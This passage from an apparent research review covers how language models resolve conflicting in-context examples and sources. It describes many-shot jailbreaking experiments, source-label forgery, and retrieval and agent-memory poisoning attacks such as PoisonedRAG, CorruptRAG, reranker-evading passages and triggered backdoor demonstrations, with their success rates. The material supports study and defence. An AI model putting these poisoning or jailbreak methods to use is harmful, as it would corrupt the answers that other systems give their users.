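Training can also work against a position bias. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how small models label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B-Base, the attention heads that read the examples' labels favoured later examples, but about two dozen other heads suppressed whichever label came last. With twelve examples, the two effects cancelled out on average, but reordering the examples still changed the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. A model with no average recency bias can therefore still be sensitive to order.

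### Harmless and harmful requests in one conversation

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the effect of order using examples of an assistant's behaviour. Their work builds on many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024. In this attack, a long series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests can lead a model to answer another one. Dai and Patel asked whether the model learns from such examples that the assistant answers everything, or learns something specific to harmful requests.

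They filled the conversation with two kinds of earlier exchanges. The assistant does what the user asks in both, but the request is ordinary in the harmless examples and one it should refuse in the harmful examples. The harmful examples conflict with the model's prior, which is to refuse. They don't strictly contradict the harmless ones, since an assistant that answers everything would produce both.

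With $N_b$ harmless (benign) examples and $N_h$ harmful ones, the hypotheses about the probability $P$ of answering a new harmful request were:

- **Total count:** $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. Every example of helpfulness counts the same.
- **Harmful count:** $P = f(N_h)$. Harmless examples make no difference, because the model would have answered those requests anyway.
- **Joint count:** $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Both kinds matter, and harmless examples either add to the effect of the harmful ones (amplification) or weaken it (dilution).

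An ideal learner choosing between the rules "answers everything" and "refuses harmful requests" would behave as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. Both rules predict the harmless examples equally well, so only the harmful examples can help the learner choose between them.

Dai and Patel tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples. They measured the compliance rate, which is the share of replies that a classifier did not count as refusals, so it includes replies of no practical use. Without examples, the rate was 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 22.4% for Gemma-4-31B, 15.7% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

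Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate should have stayed flat. It generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, but barely changed in GPT-OSS-20B. For all four models, Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis that only the total matters, but the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weak, because its results showed no significant dependence on the harmful share at any total when the harmless examples were rewritten versions of the harmful requests.

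They then kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted the regression

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

A negative $\beta_2$ means dilution, a positive one means amplification, and a value near zero fits the harmful-count hypothesis. The last column below shows the effect of going from 0 to 31 harmless examples, which multiplies the odds of answering by $32^{\beta_2}$.

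| Model | $\beta_2$ | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The dilution in Gemma and Llama is substantial. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but tiny. At a compliance rate of 10%, it would add about one percentage point.

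Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges push Gemma and Llama back toward the "helpful and harmless" behavior they were trained for. The harmless examples came first in these tests, so adding more of them left the harmful ones right next to the query, and distance can't explain the dilution. But the harmless examples may simply have taken attention away from the harmful ones. Replacing the harmless examples with neutral text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

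Training also changes the effect of harmless examples. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo that its developers released from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples raised the odds of answering a harmful request by about 38%. $\beta_2$ fell to −0.011 after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and hardly changed after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage. That is plausible for OLMo, but the comparison covers one model family and can't show whether the method or the data used at that stage made the difference.

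### Harmful examples at the end

To test the effect of order, Dai and Patel arranged 32 examples of each kind in five ways, with the harmful ones all first, all last or all in the middle, with the two kinds alternating, or in random order.

Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last. Alternating and random orders gave lower rates, and putting the harmful examples first or in the middle gave the lowest. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, all the orders were within one or two points of each other, but the examples hardly affected this model in any order, so this test doesn't show whether it has a recency bias.

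Harmful examples had about the same effect at the start as in the middle, so there was no sign of the advantage for early positions that the U-shape would suggest. The outcome probably depended on the mix of examples over a longer stretch before the query, rather than on the very last one. In the alternating order the last example was harmless, yet the models complied about as often as with a random order, where it was harmful half the time. A rule that gives each example half the weight of the next one would therefore describe these models poorly.

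The effect of order was less consistent when the numbers of harmful and harmless examples were unequal. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma's compliance rate was 51.1% when the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders. But Llama complied slightly more when the harmful examples came first (19.7%) than when the order was random (15.8%), the opposite of what a recency effect would produce. Both of Llama's rates were well below its 33.8% without any examples, so the harmless majority more than offset the 16 harmful examples.

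With 48 harmful examples and 16 harmless ones, alternating them gave Gemma a higher rate (72.5%) than putting the harmful ones last (68.3%). This is only a weak exception to the pattern of later examples winning, because both arrangements put a long run of harmful examples just before the query. In the alternating arrangement, the harmless examples ran out after 16 pairs, so the last 32 examples were all harmful.

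### Copying the format without the behaviour

A model can imitate how the examples are written without imitating the behavior they show. To separate the two, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same short phrase, either a neutral label or an expression of willingness to help. They then counted how often the model's reply began with that phrase.

Llama often copied the phrase even when it refused. Of its refusals, 86.9% began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the willing phrase. As the share of harmful examples varied, Llama's rate of copying the neutral label stayed between 86% and 92%, while its compliance rate ranged from 10.5 points below to 17 points above its rate without examples. Gemma, by contrast, used the willing phrase in 52.1% of the replies that complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that once Gemma refuses, the refusal overrides everything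 else it learned from the examples.

Adding the willing phrase to the examples also affected compliance itself, raising it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. A test that measures only format would therefore suggest that Llama follows its examples almost completely, and would miss most of Gemma's susceptibility. Camassa and Shiller's results also depended on whether the model had to produce a fixed phrase or a full response. Most tests of order use one-word labels, so it is hard to know how far their results apply to behaviour.

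### Moving the whole block of examples

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved a block of five examples around the prompt without changing their order. They placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt (the developer's instructions), or before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, using examples that didn't conflict.

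They report that early positions generally work best, which sounds like the opposite of recency bias. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models' average accuracy was:

| Place of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user's message | 68.7% |
| After the question | 45.2% |

On MMLU, the three positions before the question don't differ significantly. The only clear result is that examples work worse after the question, which is an unusual place for them. One possible reason is that causal attention prevents the model from using later examples when it processes the question's tokens. The supposed advantage of early examples on MMLU is therefore only that they come before the question.

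Results on other tasks varied more. Small models usually did best with the examples in the system prompt, while Llama 3 70B more often did best with them at the start of the user's message. On school maths problems, the 70B model did better with the examples after the question. Cobbina and Zhou found no position best for every model and task.

### Why the findings on recency and primacy disagree

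Many of the apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear what each study moved.

| Study | What moved | Conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Order of four labelled reviews | No | Last label favoured |
| Dai and Patel | Order of 64 exchanges in a dialogue | With the prior | Late harmful examples had most effect in three of four models |
| Cobbina and Zhou | Block of five examples | No | Worse after the question on MMLU; other results mixed |
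| Kurfalı and Östling | Contradictory names in a document | Yes, over facts | Direction varied by model and layout |

A model can favour the last of five examples and still do better with the whole block at the start of the prompt, because moving the block doesn't change which example comes last. The separate claim that models neglect the middle of their input comes largely from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which varied the position of relevant information and found that performance was often worst when that information was in the middle. This result is about how well models find an answer, and may not show how they choose between contradictory examples they have already found.

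The distance between the examples and the query also differs greatly between studies. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the first review was a few lines from the new one. Dai and Patel allowed up to 2,000 characters per exchange, so with 64 exchanges the first could be about 30,000 tokens away. A bias measured over a few lines could be much larger or much smaller over that distance.

Recency may also matter more when the model has little prior knowledge of the task. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports 43% stronger recency effects on such tasks, which would make the diamond sums especially sensitive to order. But the study covered only eight types of task, and its correlation of −0.49 between prior knowledge and recency could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

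These results suggest that when a long context contains examples of different behaviours, a run of examples just before the query tends to have more influence than the same run further back. Kossen and colleagues' test also supports this, and it is closer to a true conflict because the labelling rule itself changed partway through the context. There is little evidence that the first example has more influence than those in the middle, and none of these studies shows that one late example generally outweighs a consistent majority. The GPT-3 result of nearly 90% comes closest to showing this, but it was about repeating a label. For any particular model, the safest check is to run the same examples in several orders and look at individual answers as well as average accuracy.

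Even where recency bias exists, it helps with outdated records only if the newest record comes last. In the refund example, the agent retrieves records by their similarity to the new request. If the system also orders them by similarity, the record next to the query could be last Tuesday's refusal or an approval under the old policy.

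## Do models prefer examples from credible sources?

Models tend to prefer facts from credible-sounding sources, but stating the contradictory fact twice is often enough to reverse this preference. The experiments that found this gave models contradictory facts, or products and articles to choose between. None attached sources to contradictory worked examples.

### Invented facts from invented sources

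In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert invented both the facts and the sources so that the models' priors wouldn't affect the results. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory descriptions. For example, one description gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and another as 14 August 1987. Each description is a plain table, so that writing style can't sway the model, and its heading names the source, which is a government agency, a newspaper, a person or a social media user.

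The researchers gave both tables to 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, with a question and two possible answers, A and B. The source-preference score is the change in the probability of A when the sources are added:

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60% without sources, perhaps only because A's table comes first. If this rises to 75% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the score is +15 points. The researchers also tested the tables in the opposite order. If A's probability rises from 40% to 50% in that order, the average score is +12.5 points. Subtracting the probability without sources is needed because many of the models strongly favoured one position.

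All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven of them ranked both governments and newspapers above both people and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last.

All the models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favouring larger numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

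The models had to choose between two birthdays, although nothing in the tables shows which is right. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the models gave it an average probability below 10%, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources, so the preferences don't depend on forcing the models to pick one of two answers. But the researchers measured the probability of a one-character answer, and a model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

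### Asking a model which source it trusts

A developer might try to predict these preferences by asking the model which of two sources is more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models about 15 pairs of source types, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly favoured the opposite source when asked. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, preferred facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible.

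Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found a similar mismatch with whole paragraphs. Models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with how often the models followed it over one with the opposite answer. Both results suggest that testing a model on actual conflicts is safer than asking it to rate the sources.

### Two accounts, or one account twice

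When a model follows two social media users who contradict a government agency, it might be responding to the number of sources or to the repeated text. Schuster and colleagues used three designs to separate these explanations. In the first, two accounts each had their own copy of the same table. In the second, a single table named both accounts in its heading. In the third, the same account appeared above each of two identical tables. The government version always had one table.

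The results below are average shifts in the source-preference score, in percentage points, compared with one account and one table.

| | One copy of the table | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 0 (baseline) | 30.0 |
| Two accounts | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Adding a second copy of the text therefore shifts the score by about 28 to 30 points, while adding a second account shifts it by only about 4 to 6. All 13 models preferred the social media version when it appeared twice, whether the copies came from two accounts or one. When both accounts were named above a single table, the models still preferred the government version.

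A learner that weighed evidence would instead give more weight to a table repeated by a second account, which could be an independent source, than to one repeated by the same account, which adds no evidence. It could still reasonably suspect the second account of copying if the tables were identical. For an attacker, posting the same text twice works almost as well as finding a second source. Real agreement between sources may also count for little if a system merges duplicates into one entry and lists the sources at the top.

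Repetition could overturn the ranking easily partly because some of the original preferences were small. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred governments to social media by only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted the score by 33.2. Its preference for a government source over no source was larger, at 29.6 points, but repeating the version without a source shifted the score by 45.9, enough to reverse that preference too.

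### Reducing the effect of copies

The researchers first tried a prompt that told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. The prompt weakened repetition bias but usually didn't fully restore the original ranking.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to respond to a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had responded without the repetition. Training minimises

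$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D\big(f_t(C)\,\|\,f_s(C)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f_t(C)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

where $f_t$ gives the original model's answer probabilities, $f_s$ gives those of the model in training, $C$ is a prompt with two tables, and $C_R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the original preferences in place, and the second penalises any change caused by the extra copy.

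When a government source contradicted a table with no source, the training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. This preference had been about 16 points smaller than the effect of repetition and was now about 12 points larger. The difference was much smaller for governments against social media, where the preference was 9.1 points and the effect of repetition was 7.2. The training used only newspapers and people as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of sources it hadn't included.

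This result is promising, but it covers only one small model and one kind of table. The method also teaches the model to discount a second copy regardless of its source. After training, the effect of two accounts with separate tables moved closer to the already small effect of two accounts sharing a table. Discounting the second copy is right when the text was copied, but the model should not do this when a second source independently confirms the first. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, though this is harder with real documents.

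### Signs of credibility in the text

Apart from its source, a document can seem credible because it cites studies, describes its methods or looks official. Wan and colleagues tested whether such features convince models. They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave models one paragraph from each side, without the web addresses. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supports.

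Relevance to the question affected which paragraph the models followed far more than style did. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing, while adding one sentence that stated the question made the models follow it more often. However, the models were from 2023, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and were prompted to use only the text provided.

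More recent studies suggest that signs of credibility now affect models considerably. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents, which search for material and write reports, on misleading sources. The agents adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the source looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. The difference between high-authority and low-authority sources was smaller (61.0% against 46.2%).

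Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed that the evidence that makes a source look credible doesn't have to be sound. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure such as a company's customer-retention rate. One source described a plausible method and sometimes added valid or impossible statistics. One impossible confidence interval was 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400 people, when about 3.5 points would be normal.

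A source's influence score is 0 if the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 if it matches that source. When one source disagreed with all the others, its influence on Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet when Opus 4.5 reviewed only the impossible interval, it identified the exact flaw every time.

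When given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, GPT-5.4 reduced its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. Opus 4.5 was less selective, with falls of 0.39 and 0.18. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts to check the statistics produce general scepticism instead of better judgement, which is too strong for at least GPT-5.4. The checklist is unrealistic as a defence, though, because whoever writes it has to know the flaws in advance.

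### Sources that agents prefer

Agents that shop or search for their users also favour particular sources. Tests of this preference are different, because two products or articles need not contradict each other. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of items with the same content but different source names. The larger models in particular had strong preferences, which depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers.

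Khan and colleagues then used real news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Source Preference in the Wild* that such preferences can lead agents to choose worse items. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs in which one item met more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when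 it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. The median was 2% when the better item came from the preferred site, and 19% when both sites were neutral.

Training could produce such preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. The better product came from the same shop in each pair 80% of the time. When both products were equally good, the trained models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. This habit is reasonable when information is missing, but here the shop's name was no evidence of which product was better.

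Missing information seems to be part of the cause. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. When the price was missing, telling the models that a site's address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption about price with another.

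Some instructions to ignore a source do work. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), telling a model that reads both text and images to weigh only an article's evidence and ignore its outlet reduced the influence of the outlet's name by 89%. Telling a model what to rely on may work better than telling it only what to avoid, but the experiments differ too much to settle this.

### Do newer models weigh sources better?

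Some newer models do, at least when the prompt states each source's track record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which two sources gave contradictory reports. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. If these records reflect each source's accuracy, the better source's answer is seven times as likely to be right as the other's, so a model picking the likelier answer should always choose it.

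The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. To test the effect of agreement, they first repeated one report, then had a second messenger pass on the same original observation, and finally gave the second messenger an independent observation, which is the only step that adds evidence. The table shows the change in the models' choices at each step, in percentage points.

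| Model | Records swapped | Report repeated | Second messenger | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

When asked, all five models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time, but not all of them used this to choose which examples to follow. GPT-6 Sol always followed that source, while the records didn't change Qwen3.8-27B's choices at all.

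The results on agreement are more encouraging than those of Schuster and colleagues, because an independent observation had a larger effect than repetition in every model in the table. The difference is least clear for Claude Opus 4.7, because repeating the report and adding a second messenger together shifted its choices by 27 points, as much as the independent observation did. The scenarios also state which observation each report came from, which retrieved web pages rarely do. The effect of independence depended on the set-up too. In a separate test that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, it was only 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol.

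Explicit instructions helped some models that ignored the records. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and listing the facts by source with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. A related model of the same size ultimately improved about as much, but the effect never exceeded 0.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

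### Can an attacker forge the label?

In most of these experiments, the label was just text in the prompt, and the models couldn't check it. The government agencies in *Whose Facts Win?* don't exist, so models that preferred them were following an unverified label. The same is true of the circulation figures and follower counts.

Song and colleagues tested false labels by taking pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a disfavoured site, and swapping the site names without changing the content. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 points more often under the preferred name, and Llama-4-Maverick chose it 65 points more often. The effects were smaller for hotels and research papers but positive for every model.

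A label is easiest to forge when it is part of the document, such as a byline or official-looking letterhead, because whoever writes the document also writes the label. It is harder to forge when the label is the web address the page was fetched from, added by the system. In Song and colleagues' searches, most of the effect of source information came from restoring hidden web addresses, so a false byline might achieve less there. But attackers can register an address that resembles a trusted one. Khan and colleagues found that models are inconsistent at recognising different names and addresses for the same source, and rely mostly on how similar they look. They warn that attackers could exploit this. A label is therefore weak protection unless the system itself checks where each item came from.

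A planted document may not need a prestigious source. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models false documents written like encyclopedia articles, on questions the models had answered correctly from memory. The models adopted the false answer in most cases. In the wider test, which also included two older sets of false documents, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. The false documents conflicted with what the models already knew, and no second document contradicted them.

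In an agent's memory, even an accurate source label may not help the model tell bad records from good ones. If an attacker gets the agent to write a bad record, its source is the agent, the same as for the good records.

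## How do attackers get contradictory examples into a model's input?

A planted item has to get through three steps before it changes an answer. It has to enter the store, the system has to retrieve it for the query the attacker has in mind, and the model has to follow it over the honest items beside it. The chance of success is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{enters}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{enters}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

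Suppose an attacker posts a false page about a popular product on the open web. A search engine might have a 90% chance of indexing it, but the page competes with thousands of others and might have only a 5% chance of reaching the top results. If a model that sees the page follows it 70% of the time, the attack works about 3% of the time. Doubling the chance of reaching the top results would double that figure, while making the page so persuasive that the model always followed it would raise it only to 4.5%. For a company's private document store, the chances of getting a page in, having it retrieved and having the model follow it might be 2%, 95% and 90%, so the attack would work about 1.7% of the time. The main obstacle there is getting the page into the store, and a more persuasive page would raise the success rate to 1.9% at most.

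Most laboratory tests begin with the planted item already in the store. This sets the probability of getting it there to 1, so the published success rates cover only the other two steps.

The third step depends partly on how many of the retrieved items the attacker wrote. If an attacker plants $N$ items and all of them score above the honest ones, they make up $\min(N, k)/k$ of the $k$ retrieved items. Five planted items fill all of a top 5, half of a top 10 and a quarter of a top 20. The attacker's share of the items that answer the question can be larger, because some honest passages may not answer it. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent retrieves only one past task, so one planted record would be all the evidence it gets.

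Attackers have less control over where their examples appear. The system orders the retrieved items, often by similarity to the query, and whether the first or last place helps the attacker depends on the model.

### Five passages among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and planted five false passages for each in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the answer contained the attacker's chosen falsehood for 97% of the questions. Without the attack, the system answered 70% of them correctly. The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 97% across eight models of that period.

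The attacker in this test couldn't read the store or query either the retriever or the model. Zou and colleagues built each passage from two parts, one for each of two conditions, which correspond to the last two steps above. The retrieval condition is that the passage has to be among the $k$ most similar to the question. The generation condition is that a model that reads the passage alone should give the false answer. In the simplest version, the part for the retrieval condition was the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it.

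On one set of questions, neither part worked well alone. Planted copies of the question filled every retrieval slot but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question filled about half the slots and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the same kind of passage filled nearly every slot and always succeeded, so retrieval limited these passages only on the first set.

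A large store gives little protection. The retriever scores each passage separately, so adding a million legitimate passages hinders the attack only if some of them score higher than the planted ones. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items when the store held 21 million passages.

The 97% success rate mainly reflects how often planted passages override the model's prior, not how often they beat genuine passages. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, of which 4.8 on average were planted, so the model's input seldom included a genuine one. When the system retrieved more than five, success fell as more genuine passages were included. When the researchers varied the number of planted passages among the five, success was very high only with more than three. Both results fit the repetition bias that Kurfalı and Östling measured.

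### One passage against the honest ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting enough passages to outnumber the genuine ones takes a lot of resources and is easy to notice. They also found that most of the 50 ordinary queries they sampled had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. A single planted passage may therefore compete with only one or two relevant passages instead of four.

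When the attacker could add only one passage per question, the simple version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions items, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in the same study, succeeded on 85% to 97%. Its passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite it in more natural prose. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

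This exploits the same ambiguity as the refund records. If an answer really had changed last week, most documents would still give the old one. A planted claim of recent change therefore explains why the correct documents disagree with it, however many there are. The results fit this explanation. The attack succeeded about as often whether the system retrieved 5 passages or 30. Adding more correct passages cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut that of CorruptRAG's template version only from 97% to 80%.

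The cue in CorruptRAG's planted texts is a claimed date, rather than a late position in the input or a command. When Zhang and colleagues used a model to detect planted texts, it caught 95% of those that contained explicit instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's.

How researchers count successes matters more when the input also contains honest passages. *PoisonedRAG* and many later papers count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Llama-3-8B and scored the replies both by this method and with a second model as judge. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies contained the false answer, but the judge model classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear. On Natural Questions, 64 replies contained the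 false answer and 42 were classified as endorsing it. For 14 of the 60 HotpotQA questions, the model's reply had contained the false answer even before the attack.

Zou and colleagues compared their own counts with human readers' judgments and found little difference, probably because their planted passages had displaced nearly all the genuine ones, leaving the model with only one answer. A model given two conflicting answers may well mention both.

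Even so, the planted passages clearly caused the false answers. Of the 46 HotpotQA replies that contained the false answer only after the attack, 45 no longer contained it when Dahal and Xiong removed the planted text. With five planted passages, 96 of 100 replies contained the false answer, and in all 96 cases at least one of the passages could produce it by itself. The extra passages apparently help by displacing genuine ones, not by combining into a stronger argument. Results were nearly the same for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the false answer appearing in 57 replies with one planted passage and 95 with five.

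Dahal and Xiong also tried a passage designed to lead the model to the false answer only when combined with a true passage. With Llama-3-8B, only 27 of 311 attempts produced the false answer, and only 7 of those depended on both passages. With the 70B model, none did.

### Systems that check relevance twice

Many RAG systems now add a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the query and reorders the list. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested the older attacks on a system that retrieves 100 candidates and passes the best five to the model. They planted five passages per question, even for CorruptRAG, which normally uses one. They counted an attack as successful if the model's first sentence contained the false answer.

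The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, with the average number of planted passages among the final five.

| Attack | Planted, no reranker | Success | Planted, with reranker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 4.6 | 72.6% | 1.2 | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG (template) | 4.7 | 85.8% | 0.1 | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.8 | 27.2% |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 4.9 | 91.8% | 2.8 | 63.0% |
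| New attack, reranker known | 4.8 | 82.2% | 4.2 | 72.2% |

The reranker stopped the older attacks at the second step. The template version of CorruptRAG, which is very effective once a model reads it, almost never reached the model. This may be partly because the researchers added the question to every candidate passage, legitimate or planted, before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a passage that already contains it. The table therefore doesn't show how well an ordinary reranker would work alone.

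Yang and colleagues then attacked this system with passages written in the direct, confident and focused style that rerankers tend to favour. This restored most of the lost success without access to the reranker. An attacker who has the reranker's weights can do better by changing about 1% of a passage's characters. A single passage altered this way still succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items, but on only 31.6% of items in MS-MARCO, a set of questions with documents from the web. Attacks on a system with a reranker therefore succeed less often than the older figures of over 90% suggest.

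These experiments mostly used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might reject more of what it retrieves. The five recent models in Luo and colleagues' study adopted planted falsehoods in most cases, but they were given no genuine document that contradicted the falsehoods. How often a leading model of late 2026 would follow one planted passage over several genuine ones is still unknown.

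### Altered and triggered demonstrations

The attacks described so far all plant facts. To change how a model handles a task, an attacker has to plant or alter a demonstration. When a developer's prompt contains a fixed set of examples, every example is in the input for every query, so the attacker doesn't have to get a planted one retrieved. The difficulty is in changing the prompt or the pool its examples come from.

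An attacker may need to insert only one example, since a single altered example was often enough to mislead the models in Jiao and colleagues' experiment. They used simple wrong examples and did not search for the most damaging ones, so a deliberate attack could do more harm.

Other planted demonstrations affect the answer only when the query contains a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker chose in advance. This makes them hard to notice. Suppose the answers in the diamond examples are sums when both numbers are below 100 and products when either is above 100. These examples don't contradict each other, because a single rule with an exception fits them all. A model that learns this rule will multiply when a number is above 100, but a developer who tests the prompt only on small numbers will see only correct answers.

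A trigger can act at either of the last two steps. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes backdoor attacks on in-context learning in which poisoned demonstrations already in the prompt teach the model to link the trigger to the attacker's output. It also describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack in which the system retrieves the poisoned demonstrations when the trigger phrase appears in an instruction. Both attacks rely on similarity between the query and the planted item, not on planted items making up most of the store.

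Triggered attacks also require someone to put the trigger into a query. Getting the examples into the model's input can also be harder than the success rates suggest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that AgentPoison assumes the attacker can write directly to the database. Their own triggered attack on agent memory needs only conversation and succeeds up to 95% of the time.

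Attackers can get text into a model's input through tool outputs, without access to the store or the prompt. For example, they can send a message to an agent that reads email. In laboratory tests reported in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), about 98% of planted messages entered the agents' memory and about 60% later affected what the agents did. The messages could contain false facts, such as a colleague's new email address, as well as instructions, so the tests are only indirect evidence about worked examples. They also don't show that anyone has attacked a deployed agent this way.

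### Repeated claims on the open web

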